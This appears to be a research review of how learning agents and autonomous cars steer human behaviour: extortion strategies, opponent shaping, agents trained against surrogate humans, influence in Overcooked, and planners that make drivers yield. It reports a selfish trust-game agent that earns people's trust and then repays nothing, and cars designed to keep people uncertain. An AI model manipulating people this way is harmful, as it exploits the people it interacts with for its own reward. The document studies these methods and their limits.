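In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students in Germany each played 60 rounds against a computer program. The students did not know what they were playing against or how long the game would last. Sixteen faced the program in the table with $\varphi = 1/13$, and 14 faced a milder extortioner. The other 30 faced "generous" programs, which enforce a similar relation between the two players' scores, but measured from 3 instead of 1. The stronger generous program's score falls short of 3 by three times as much as the person's score does.

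The extortionate programs beat their opponents but earned less than the generous programs, although in theory they should have earned more. The strong extortionate version averaged €0.192 per round, and the strong generous version averaged €0.237. People cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortion and 67.7% against generosity, whereas theory predicted that everyone would learn to cooperate in every round. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing extortion refused to cooperate, compared with one person in 30 facing generosity.

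Against the strong extortioner, cooperating in 10% fewer of the rounds cost a person €0.011 per round and the program €0.029. The program lost 2.6 times as much as the person, close to the factor of 3 that the enforced relation predicts. Because the rule gives the machine three points for each point the person gains, a person who gives up one point also takes three from the machine.

Hilbe and colleagues interpret the refusals as punishment motivated by fairness, and more than half of the students said afterward that equality had affected their decisions. But some students may not have learned that cooperating would earn them more. The extortionate programs never cooperate after both players have defected, so to restart cooperation, a person must first accept a payoff of 0, and even then the strong version cooperates in return only about half the time. The strong generous program cooperates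 after mutual defection 36% of the time. Hilbe and colleagues answer that both kinds of program offered similar incentives to cooperate. That is true over the long run, but the incentive is harder to discover when the program never cooperates first.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested the strong versions of both programs on 256 students. Some played 500 rounds instead of 60, and some knew their opponent was a computer. The extortionate program earned more than the generous one only when people played 500 rounds and knew they faced a computer. It then averaged 2.94 points per round, compared with 2.26 for the generous program. People facing the extortionate program cooperated in 56% of the first 100 rounds and 76% of the last 100. In the last 60 rounds, the program averaged 3.13 points per round, more than it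 would have earned from constant mutual cooperation.

People cooperated about equally often with both programs, in 68% and 65% of rounds. The extortionate program earned more because the two programs' rules split the gains differently. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine. People may also have expected a computer to stick to its strategy, which would make holding out pointless. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether a human known to follow a fixed strategy would have the same effect.

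People also try extortion on one another, with mixed results. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that extortion succeeded only in games where it was part of a Nash equilibrium, and that cooperation broke down in the others. Having power over the other player helps. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players could replace their partners. Those who used extortion earned 27.1 cents on average and their partners earned 16.1 cents, while those who did not use it earned 22.1 cents.

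### Anticipating how the other side learns

An extortionate program follows a fixed rule while the other player adapts. In opponent shaping, the agent is also learning, and it takes into account how its actions change what the other player learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced this approach with a method called LOLA.

Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the adjustable numbers that determine how two programs play, and let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the total rewards that each can expect. An ordinary, "naive" learner changes $\theta_1$ in the direction that raises $V_1$ and treats $\theta_2$ as fixed. A LOLA learner tries to maximize $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2)$, its reward after the other program has taken one naive learning step, $\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$. This leads to the update

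$$\Delta\theta_1 = \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1 + \delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1\big)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$$

Here $\delta$ and $\eta$ are the sizes of the two programs' learning steps. The first term is the naive learner's update. The second multiplies how much a change in the other program's play would affect the LOLA learner's reward by how much a change in the LOLA learner's play would alter what the other program learns. This product pushes the LOLA learner toward play that teaches the other program to do what benefits the LOLA learner.

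For example, suppose one program chooses how much help to give, $x$, and another chooses how much work to do, $y$. Their rewards are $V_1 = y - x^2/2$ and $V_2 = xy - y^2/2$, so giving help directly lowers the helper's reward but makes work more rewarding for the other program. A naive helper accounts only for the direct loss and cuts $x$ to 0. The other program then stops working, and both rewards fall to 0. For a LOLA helper, the second term adds $\delta\eta$ to each update, so $x$ and $y$ both settle at $\eta$ instead of 0. For moderate values of $\eta$, both programs earn more than they would with a naive helper.

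Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that pays −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Two naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, while two LOLA learners averaged −1.06. The LOLA learners usually learned tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. When a LOLA learner played a naive one, both did better than two naive learners do together, but the LOLA learner gained more, scoring −1.28 to the naive learner's −1.54.

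Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues replaced LOLA's second term with something easier to calculate in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Many reinforcement learning programs already keep track of an action's advantage, which is how much more reward it leads to than the program would expect on average in that situation. Write $A^1_t$ and $A^2_t$ for the advantages to the agent and to the other party at time $t$. Advantage Alignment has the agent learn in the usual way, but from a modified advantage:

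$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{i<t}\gamma^{\,t-i}A^1_i\Big)A^2_t$$

The number $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, gives less weight to distant rounds, and $\beta$ reflects how strongly the other party's choices depend on the reward it expects.

The first term represents ordinary self-interest. If the interaction has gone better than average for the agent so far, the sum in brackets is positive, and the added term makes the agent more likely to choose actions that benefit the other party and less likely to choose ones that hurt it. If it has gone worse than average, the sum is negative and the effect reverses. The other party therefore gets better results after helping the agent than after hurting it, and learns to help. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this produced behavior close to tit-for-tat.

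Duque and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, LOLA's update can take a form similar to their own method's, which suggests that both methods work through the same kind of reciprocity. They also tested their method on a game in which seven players pick apples that stop growing back if too few are left. Their best agent scored 1.63 on a normalized scale, and the next best method scored 0.94. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) studies the version for many players.

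In the original papers on LOLA and Advantage Alignment, programs played only against other programs. Using these methods on people poses practical problems. In some LOLA experiments, each update used a batch of 4,000 games, far more than a person would play before the machine changed its behavior. Advantage Alignment needs an estimate of the other party's rewards. Duque and colleagues made each side's values public when they tested it in a bargaining game, but people don't usually announce theirs.

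### Practicing on a surrogate human

When there are too few games with people to train an agent, it can be trained on a surrogate human, a model fitted to human data. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) first recorded people doing a task under ordinary conditions. They fitted a small neural network to predict each choice from the person's earlier choices and the results of those choices. Then they froze the network and used reinforcement learning to train an agent against it, rewarding the agent when the network produced the desired behavior.

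Finally, they tested the agent on new people. In two of the three tasks, the network tracked each person's choices during the test and gave the agent a running summary of what that person had likely learned.

| Task | People in the training data | People in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | People chose the target square 70% of the time |
| Pressing a key or holding back | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors per person, compared with 9.5 under a random order |
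| Trust game, selfish agent | 232 | 209 | The agent earned more than a random player or the fairness-seeking agent |
| Trust game, fairness-seeking agent | 232 | 155 | The gap in earnings was smaller than with a random player or the selfish agent |

In the task with two squares, the agent decided before each choice which squares would carry a reward. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each side, so it couldn't just reward people whenever they chose the target. Instead, it put rewards on the target when the person was likely to choose it and on the other square when they were unlikely to, so people never saw most of the rewards on the other square. Some simulated people tended to return to the target after trying the other square and getting nothing. The agent exploited this habit by putting a reward on the other square just as they left it.

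Dezfouli and colleagues compared the 70% with an even split of choices, not with the choices of a group whose rewards were placed at random. The key-pressing task did include a comparison group that saw the symbols in random order, and the effect there was smaller. People had to press a key for a common symbol and not press it for a rare one, which appeared in 10% of 350 trials. The agent controlled only the order of the symbols and received no information about the person's performance. It put more of the rare symbols near the end, where people in the training data had made more mistakes, and this raised the number of errors by about a quarter.

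In each of the trust game's ten rounds, the person received 20 units and could invest any part of them with the agent. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the agent chose how much to pay back. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one agent to earn as much as possible and another to make both players' total earnings equal.

Both the selfish agent and the fairness-seeking agent made high repayments in early rounds to gain people's trust, but whether people benefited depended on what the agent was rewarded for. The selfish agent later cut its repayments sharply and paid back nothing in the last round. The fairness-seeking agent later repaid in proportion to what people invested. It needed people to invest because a person who invests less than 5 of their 20 units ends up ahead of the agent even when it pays back nothing. If the person invests 10, the agent receives 30 and can pay back 10,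 which leaves both with 20.

### Influence that was not in the data

Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did not use a simulated person. In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns from a fixed set of recordings, without any practice. The recordings showed pairs of people playing a version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Twenty of the games were ordinary. In five others, one player also had to move ingredients onto counters, and the partner did not know about this extra task.

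The researchers then changed the goal. In one version, the team earned double points if the human delivered the soup, but the human players did not know this. The agent learned to put a plate on the counter near its partner and go to fetch ingredients. In one game, the person dropped an onion, took the plate and served the soup.

Hong and colleagues checked that nobody in the recordings had passed a plate like this. Some players had put plates on counters, though, and some had picked up plates that happened to be nearby. The algorithm calculates the value of an action by tracing rewards backward through the recorded steps. A plate near the partner was valuable because it could lead to the partner delivering soup, so putting one there was valuable too. The algorithm had combined the two behaviors into a new way of influencing people.

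According to Science News Explores' *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video game*, teams with this agent averaged 220 points, about 50% more than with the next best training method. In another version of the game, where soup made only with tomatoes earned double, these teams averaged 165 points, about twice as many as other teams.

Hong and colleagues also wanted the agent to change a partner's strategy for the rest of the game. They added a network that estimated the partner's strategy from recent moves, and the agent chose its actions partly from this estimate. When the partner headed for the onions, the agent stood in the way until the partner turned to the tomatoes. It is less clear that the agent invented blocking than that it invented passing the plate, because the researchers had told one player in each recorded pair about the tomato bonus to encourage that player to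 influence the other.

To check whether the agent changed what people did, the researchers paired it with a scripted partner that always chose onions. The agent lost its advantage over agents trained with other methods, so its higher scores with people probably came from changes in their behavior. Teams also earned more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100, but this is weaker evidence because the first soup takes time to cook and people may improve with practice anyway. Only ten people tested the agents, in a game much simpler than most real work.

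### What the methods depend on

The extortion rule enforces its split without a model of the person, although the person has to care enough about points to go along with it. The other methods depend on predicting how someone will learn. In the task with two squares, Dezfouli and colleagues tested each agent on the kind of learner the other had been trained for. The agent trained on human data got a standard learning algorithm to choose the target only 55% of the time, and the agent trained on that algorithm got the model of people to choose it 58% of the time. Each agent had reached 70% or more against the kind of learner it was trained for.

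LOLA has a similar weakness. In a game where two programs collect colored coins, taking only one's own color is the cooperative choice. LOLA learners made that choice about 80% of the time when they had access to each other's internal settings, but only about 60% when they had to estimate those settings from behavior.

Steering people can also make a good model of them less accurate. A surrogate human learns from people in ordinary conditions, and an agent that succeeds in changing their behavior may take them into situations that the data don't cover. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small to limit this problem. They suggest repeating the process and correcting the model with new human data each time.

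A method needs more rounds when people have to learn during the game than when the machine has learned beforehand. Sixty rounds were too few for people to learn to go along with an extortionate program, but 500 were enough for many. The selfish agent in the trust game needed only ten because it had already practiced on the surrogate and relied on people's existing habit of investing more after a generous repayment.

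These methods all work less well if the person figures out what the machine is doing. *COLA* (2022), which presents a variant of LOLA, describes LOLA agents as "arrogant" because they try to shape the other player without allowing for that player's attempts to shape them. An extortioner that adapts is also vulnerable, and *Outlearning extortioners* argues that "unbending" strategies can lead to fairness and cooperation.

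In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi had people play a repeated competitive game that put one side at a disadvantage. That side should have chosen its highest-payoff option least often. When people played each other, most participants' choices best fitted a model in which players consider how their own moves influence the opponent. Nearly a third fitted simpler models, and fewer than 10% seemed just to repeat whatever had paid off. The pattern was similar when people played against programs.

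Disadvantaged players who reasoned more about their opponent's responses lost by less. Their opponents earned fewer points, but the players themselves did not earn significantly more, so this reasoning helped them mainly by making them harder to exploit.

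## Do self-driving cars make people yield, and does the effect last?

In simulators, autonomous cars have made people slow down and give way. The effect shrank within a few dozen encounters when the car's software modeled people as always reacting the same way, but lasted longer when the software accounted for people adapting. People who think about how an opponent will respond are harder to exploit, and anyone who often drives near the same kind of autonomous car has many chances to learn how it responds.

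### Planning around a driver's reaction

The planner that Sadigh and colleagues introduced in 2016 treats driving near a person as a Stackelberg game in which the autonomous car leads. To predict the driver's best response to each plan, the planner needs an estimate of the driver's reward, $R_H$. They wrote this reward as a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from other cars. They estimated the weights by inverse reinforcement learning, which finds the rewards that best explain people's behavior. The method assumes that people usually pick good maneuvers but sometimes make mistakes, so it sets the probability of a maneuver proportional to $\exp(R_H)$. A driver choosing between maneuvers with rewards of 2 and 1 would then pick the better one about 73% of the time. The data for this step come from people driving in a simulator, according to Sadigh's 2020 article in the National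 Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering*.

A made-up example shows why such a planner merges ahead of people. Suppose the driver's estimated reward is 3 for keeping up speed and 2 for slowing down, minus 5 for coming very close to another car. If the autonomous car stays in its lane, the driver earns more by keeping up speed. If it merges ahead, keeping up speed earns 3 − 5 = −2 and slowing down earns 2, so the planner predicts that the driver will slow down and the merge will be safe. A planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle predicts the same speed in both cases, so it predicts a near miss if it merges ahead and merges behind instead.

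The same calculation can lead a car to back up at an intersection. While the car is close to the crossing point, the model predicts that the other driver will wait to avoid a collision. If the car backs up slightly, going becomes the better option for that driver. The planner would choose this only if its reward is higher when the other driver goes first.

The researchers chose the intended effect in some tests, but they did not write a rule for either maneuver. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, explain that the car can target a specific outcome, such as getting a person to change lanes, and the planner then finds actions to achieve it.

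In the 2016 user study, people drove a simulated car near another whose software was designed to make them slow down, change lanes, speed up or go first at an intersection. Measurements of the position and speed of each person's car showed that people's driving changed in the intended ways. The study did not test whether people would keep reacting that way once the other car's actions were familiar.

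Drivers also differ, and the 2018 version of the planner could probe them. It rewarded the car for reducing its uncertainty about a driver's style or attention:

$$r_R = H(b^t) - H(b^{t+1}) + \lambda\, r_{\text{goal}}$$

Here $b^t$ is the probabilities that the software gives to different kinds of driver at time $t$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the car's ordinary goal counts. The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty, and is zero when one possibility is certain and highest when all are equally likely. With this reward, the car inched forward at an intersection to find out whether the other driver would let it through. This produced significantly better estimates than just watching.

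### Fewer people yield with experience

Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, had each participant meet an autonomous car with a planner of this kind 36 times, 12 each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. Forty-five people took part online, where they watched an animation of the start of each encounter and chose from a menu whether to yield or try to pass. Another ten drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals. Both groups scored points for making progress, staying on the road and avoiding collisions.

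The car was programmed to slow the person down, with a reward that fell as the person's speed rose and no courtesy penalty for the time the person lost. The planner was designed for a game of chicken against someone with much more to lose from a crash. A collision subtracted 10 points from the car's reward but, in the car's model of the person, 100 points from the person's.

People yielded or slowed down at first, but did so less with experience. Online participants chose to pass significantly more often in their last encounter than in their first on the highway and at the intersection. At the roundabout they rarely yielded even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way. The in-person drivers got significantly farther along the road in their last encounter than in their first in all three settings. They had learned to anticipate and avoid the car, for example by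 changing lanes and passing on the other side.

Better driving skills probably don't explain the change. The in-person drivers first practiced without the autonomous car until they reached expert-level scores, and the online participants only had to pick an option from a menu. The study leaves unclear how much of the change was specific to autonomous cars, because no participant faced a human driver making the same moves. Sagheb and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Cooper and colleagues in which robots quickly lost their influence over people in a simple repeated driving game.

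### Why a fixed model of the driver fails

The planner treated every encounter as a new game and always predicted that the driver would slow down if the car merged. But yielding is a driver's best response only if the driver thinks the car is likely enough to go. In the chicken game with a crash payoff of 0, that means a probability above 50%. Suppose a driver yields at first because they think there is an 80% chance that the car will go. If the driver later finds that the car backs off when challenged, that estimate may fall to 40%, and going becomes the driver's better choice.

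This driver values speed and safety as much as before, so a planner that perfectly estimates what the driver wants can still mispredict the driver's behavior.

A fixed model also leaves out the possibility that merging in front of someone today makes them more likely to block the car tomorrow. If it does, the car would do better to save the maneuver for when it matters most, but a planner that treats each encounter separately can't make this trade-off.

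In their 2025 paper, Sagheb and colleagues replaced the fixed model with one in which the person's strategy is a hidden state that the robot's actions change:

$$a_H^t = \pi_H(s^t, z^t)$$

$$z^{t+1} = g_s(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, z^t, \phi^t)$$

$$\phi^{t+1} = g_l(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, \phi^t)$$

In the first line, the person's action $a_H$ depends on the visible situation $s$ and the person's current strategy $z$, such as driving defensively or aggressively. In the second, the strategy changes in response to what both sides do, according to a set of rules $\phi$, which might include driving defensively after a car cuts in. In the third, the rules themselves can change. After the tenth time a car cuts in, the person's rule might be to speed up and close the gap.

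The robot can't observe $z$ or $\phi$, so it assigns probabilities to their possible values and updates those probabilities after each of the person's actions. It then looks for the actions that will earn the most total reward, taking into account how they affect $z$ and $\phi$. This is called a mixed-observability Markov decision process, because the software can see part of the situation and has to infer the rest. An exact solution is usually too hard to compute, so the researchers used approximations.

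Sagheb and colleagues show that earlier planners are simplified versions of this one. The 2016 approach replaces $z$ with the car's planned actions, as if the driver could see them in advance, and has no $\phi$. Other methods let the person's strategy change, but only by fixed rules.

In one simulation, the new planner met each simulated driver 100 times. The drivers normally responded to the planner's car, but became more aggressive if it had merged in front of them in more than three of the last six encounters. After a crash, they went back to responding. The new planner slowed these drivers more than the fixed-model planner did and had fewer collisions. However, its model already allowed for this switch, so the simulation doesn't show that the planner could discover a way of adapting that its model didn't include.

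### Keeping people uncertain

The 2022 paper by Sagheb and colleagues had tried a simpler remedy, which was to make the robot harder to predict. The researchers tested three ways of doing this in simulation. They added random noise to the robot's actions, rewarded it for taking paths it had not taken before, or rewarded it for keeping people unsure about its goals. The third method adds a term to the robot's total reward:

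$$R_R + \lambda H(b^{i+1})$$

Here $b^{i+1}$ is the person's belief, before the next encounter, about whether the robot is trying to avoid collisions. The 2018 planner used entropy in the opposite way, to reduce the car's own uncertainty about the driver. In the simulations, the third method slowed all five kinds of artificial driver more than the fixed-model planner or random noise did.

Sagheb and colleagues then used a drone to test this method on 11 people. The participants walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks for a tower while the drone flew across their path. In 25 of each person's encounters, the drone used the fixed model and always backed off when the person came within a certain distance. In the other 25, it used the new method and switched at random between backing off early and backing off only when the person was very close.

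The unpredictable drone spent significantly less time flying backward, which the researchers interpret as a sign that people yielded to it more. The measure is imperfect because time spent in reverse also depends on the drone's own rule for backing off. In their statistical test, the researchers also counted hundreds of crossings by the same 11 people as separate observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The fixed-model drone reversed more in its last eight encounters than in its first eight, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

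A later experiment, in the 2025 paper, is stronger evidence about driving. Twenty people used a wheel and pedals to drive a simulated car near an autonomous car whose goal was again to slow them down. The autonomous car used either the fixed model, the fixed model plus random noise, or the hidden-state model. Each person encountered each version 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection, for a total of 180 encounters.

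All three versions influenced people at the start. Over time, people learned to counter the first two, but the hidden-state version kept slowing people down on the highway and crossing ahead of them at the intersection. Averaged over all encounters, people made significantly less progress near the hidden-state version in both settings. It had fewer collisions than either of the others at the intersection, and about as many as the version with random noise on the highway.

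Participants rated the hidden-state version as the hardest to predict and said they had changed their own driving more because of it. Unpredictability alone was apparently not enough, since adding random noise to the fixed model did not preserve its influence. Lasting influence may have depended on the software accounting for people's later reactions when it chose its actions.

Thirty encounters per setting is a small number compared with years of driving, and each encounter involved only one car and one person. With more people, the software has to track a separate $z$ and $\phi$ for each, which quickly makes the calculation too large. Sagheb and colleagues leave open which shortcuts would work.

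### Being predictable at a crossing

Keeping people uncertain helped robots slow them down or go first, but predictability seems to help when both parties benefit from getting through smoothly. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, in which 96 people played a keyboard game in pairs, with 3,456 encounters in total. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, both heading for the same crossing.

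Each player started with 50 points, lost some for time spent speeding up or slowing down, and gained 50 for crossing first. In a collision, the player controlling the vehicle scored −100 and the player controlling the pedestrian −150. Encounters lasted about six seconds. Players changed partners after each encounter and never knew whom they were playing, so it was hard to settle into an arrangement with anyone.

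Yang and colleagues then tested five language models. Because the models were too slow to play live, the researchers inserted them into recordings of the human games. At each of 6,924 moments, a model took over one player for two seconds and chose a new target speed every half second, while the other player moved as recorded. A small neural network trained on the human games estimated how likely the players were to collide and how likely the model's player was to cross first.

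The table compares the models with the people they replaced, first with a plain description of the game and then with instructions based on human norms.

| Model | Plain description: collision risk | Plain description: chance of crossing first | With norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, Llama-4-Maverick | Higher | No higher | Lower collision risk than people, same chance of crossing first |
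| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | Higher | Higher | No higher collision risk, higher chance of crossing first |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | Lower | Lower | Still cautious, but less so than with the other instructions tested |

Four of the five models erred toward collision and one toward excess caution. The researchers chose small, fast models partly because the task requires quick decisions. Telling the models to infer the other player's intentions first did not significantly reduce the collision risk. Telling them to put safety first did reduce it significantly, but also made them much less likely than people to cross first.

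To find the norms, Yang and colleagues compared encounters in which the two players had a high combined score with those that went badly, and found three differences.

**Outcome predictability.** In good encounters, it was clear early on who would cross first. The researchers measured this with the entropy of the three possible outcomes, which were pedestrian first, vehicle first and collision:

$$h = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

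The entropy $h$ is about 1.58 if all three outcomes are equally likely, and about 0.57 if one has a 90% chance and the others 5% each. In the best encounters, entropy fell quickly because one player sped up while the other held a steady speed. In collisions, it stayed high until late.

**Value alignment.** One player has to claim priority and the other concede it. Yang and colleagues expressed each player's behavior as an angle, from 0° for completely selfish to 90° for completely altruistic. The two angles added up to about 90° in good encounters, less when both players raced ahead, and more when both held back.

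The player who started closer to the crossing or moving faster usually went first. When neither had such an advantage, the vehicle was more likely to go first, which fits a game of chicken in which the pedestrian had more to lose from a collision.

The researchers trained small, fast programs to copy the decisions that DeepSeek's model made under each set of instructions, then had them play live against people. The program trained on the norm-based decisions achieved a combined score nearly four times as high as the one trained on decisions made with the plain description. It also scored 43% higher than pairs of people, although the scores for those pairs came from the earlier recordings rather than new games played at the same time.

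Much of this gain came from avoiding collisions. The norm-based program's combined score was only 12% higher than that of the program trained on safety-first decisions, so the safety-first program must also have outscored pairs of people, by about 28%.

The norms worked without making people yield every time. People averaged 68 points against the norm-based program, more than against any other program. A player can score at most 100 by crossing first and at most 50 by crossing second, so people must have crossed first in at least 36% of encounters. The program apparently took priority in some encounters and yielded in others.

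The results from Yang and colleagues and from Sagheb and colleagues are compatible because the agents had different goals. A person who can predict a car can coordinate with it, but can also work around it. Being predictable can therefore help an agent that shares a crossing with people but hinder one that has to delay the same person repeatedly.

### Automatic braking, automatic steering and taking turns

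Automation can also change whether people yield to one another. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) recruited 300 people online to drive small robot cars by remote control. They played in 150 pairs, for ten rounds each. In each round, two cars drove toward each other on a one-lane road, and each driver earned up to $1.50 for reaching the other end quickly. Drivers could avoid a crash by leaving the road, but this cut their speed by 75%.

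Let $b$ be the value of an unobstructed trip and $c$ the cost of swerving. One driver's payoffs are then

| | Other driver goes straight | Other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Goes straight** | 0 | $b$ |
| **Swerves** | $b - c$ | $b - c$ |

This is a game of chicken, and two drivers who take turns giving way earn $b - c/2$ each on average. Automatic steering makes the cars swerve at the last moment, so when both drivers go straight, each earns $b - c^*$ instead of 0, where $c^*$ is the payoff lost to an automatic swerve. If $c^*$ is no larger than $c$, going straight is always at least as good as giving way. Automatic braking stops the car once before a collision but leaves the decision to the driver.

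Half of the 120 pairs in the main experiment could also send each other two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table gives the share of rounds in which one driver gave way and the share that were part of a turn-taking sequence.

| Assistance | One driver gave way, no messages | Took turns, no messages | Took turns, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
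| Automatic steering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | Similar to braking alone | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic braking made people drive more slowly, which gave them time to work out who would go first. With automatic steering, they drove faster and usually left the swerving to the machine. Even when one driver swerved early, it was often too late for the other to benefit. Messages didn't help because people with automatic steering rarely sent them and often passed each other before a message arrived.

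Shirado and colleagues also found that when the other car approached fast, people took its speed as a sign that its driver would not swerve, so they yielded by swerving themselves. Autonomous cars that merge assertively rely on other drivers making the same inference.

The loss of turn-taking did not lower people's earnings. Among pairs who could send messages, drivers with automatic steering earned $0.654 per round and those without assistance earned $0.558. Drivers with automatic steering also earned more than the pairs who took turns without it. But regardless of earnings, people were more satisfied with their partners when the partners gave way to them, and automatic steering removed most chances to give way.

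The other 30 pairs had automatic steering for only half the game. When the researchers switched it on after round five, people quickly stopped giving way. When they switched it off, people did not give way significantly more often. Shirado and colleagues conclude that the assistance had a lasting effect on how people treated each other. However, the result for switching it off comes from 15 pairs over five rounds, so people may have needed more time to readjust.

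The steering system changed the payoffs of a game between two people, and they responded to the change. None of this is influence in the strict sense, because the system had no reward that depended on the other driver.

### From simulators to public roads

Except for the indoor drone, the studies by Sadigh and colleagues and Sagheb and colleagues used simulated cars. Yang and colleagues used a keyboard game, and Shirado and colleagues used miniature cars on a model road. None of these experiments put participants at risk of injury in a crash, and avoiding injury is one of the main reasons to yield on a real road.

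A follow-up experiment shows that the setting matters. In *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) had 240 people play the same driving game in pairs, with either miniature robot cars or virtual cars in a matching virtual scene. Participants knew which kind they were driving. The table gives the results without automatic steering.

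| | Virtual cars | Robot cars |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes, no messages | 18.7% | 11.3% |
| Crashes, with messages | 22.7% | 10.7% |
| Took turns, no messages | 15.3% | 4.7% |
| Took turns, with messages | 17.3% | 24.7% |

People crashed less when the cars were real, even though the money at stake was the same. Turn-taking became less common with real cars when people could not send messages and more common when they could. With automatic steering, nobody took turns in either setting.

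Simulators may therefore overstate how willing people are to risk a collision. If so, some drivers who learned to push past an autonomous car in the experiments by Sagheb and colleagues might have been more careful on a real road. But the turn-taking results suggest that no single correction would let researchers predict real traffic from simulator results.

This line of research has not yet produced field data showing that an autonomous car's planned action caused human drivers to yield. Recordings of ordinary traffic show who went first, but researchers can't control the starting positions and speeds, and a driver who brakes near an autonomous car might have been about to brake anyway. Waymo has made its cars more assertive, but to learn whether this makes people yield more, researchers would have to compare similar encounters with the more and less assertive versions. To test whether the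 effect lasts, they would also need to know how often each driver had met the cars before.

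## Do people give way to machines, or take advantage of them?

Drivers can safely cut off a car that always yields. But people often pass up such chances to take advantage of one another, so we can't predict from game theory alone whether they will take advantage of machines. In many experiments, people treat a counterpart worse when they believe it is a machine. Researchers call this the machine penalty, and it can mean cooperating less or giving the counterpart a smaller share of the gains.

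### Trusted but not repaid

People might cooperate less with machines because they expect machines to be selfish, or because they take advantage of machines they expect to cooperate. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested these explanations in nine online experiments with 1,975 participants in total. Each participant played a game once, with either an anonymous person or an AI agent. In the first four experiments, participants also predicted what the other player would do, and the agent cooperated as often as people did in the same game.

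One of these was a trust game. The first player could end the game, which left both players with 30 points, or continue. The second player could then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. The first player cooperated by continuing, and the second by choosing 70 points each. In chicken, players cooperated by yielding.

| Decision | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with the AI |
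|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

None of the differences in expectations was statistically significant. People cooperated significantly less with the AI only where they could gain by letting down a cooperative partner. In the stag hunt, a player who did this finished ahead of the partner but earned 50 points instead of 100, and cooperation rates with the AI and with a person differed little. This suggests that people wanted the extra points, not simply to beat the machine.

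In this version of chicken, players who both yielded got 70 points each, and players who both went got nothing. If only one went, that player got 100 and the other got 20. Against an opponent who yields 69% of the time, going earns 69 points on average and yielding earns 54.5. In game theory terms, going was therefore the better choice for someone who cared only about points. People's frequent yielding to other people needs a further explanation, such as guilt or a sense of fairness.

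The last experiment supports the explanation based on guilt. In a new game, the second player could take a risk that benefited only the first player. The first player then chose between an even split and taking everything. When the second player was a person, 43% of first players chose the even split, compared with 22% when it was an AI. Those who took everything reported feeling less guilty if the second player was an AI.

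The evidence that people exploit AI is strongest for the trust game and less secure for chicken, the game that most resembles an encounter in traffic. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests for the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, and two-sided tests would put both results just above the usual 5% threshold. When they repeated two of the games with different descriptions of the AI, people again exploited it in the trust game, but in chicken more people yielded to it than before. The researchers attribute the change in chicken partly to weaker exploitation and partly to greater caution during the COVID-19 pandemic.

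### Other countries and repeated games

The participants in those experiments came from the United States. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared their results in the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with those of 600 people in Japan. In the trust game, 66% of Japanese second players shared with a person and 56% with an AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the prisoner's dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated about equally often with people and with AIs. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 for Americans who had done the same.

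The comparison is good evidence that the effect was smaller in Japan than in the United States, but weaker evidence that there was no effect in Japan. When Karpus and colleagues pooled the choices that offered a chance to exploit a partner, 61% of Japanese participants cooperated with an AI and 69% with a person. The data also come from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT was released.

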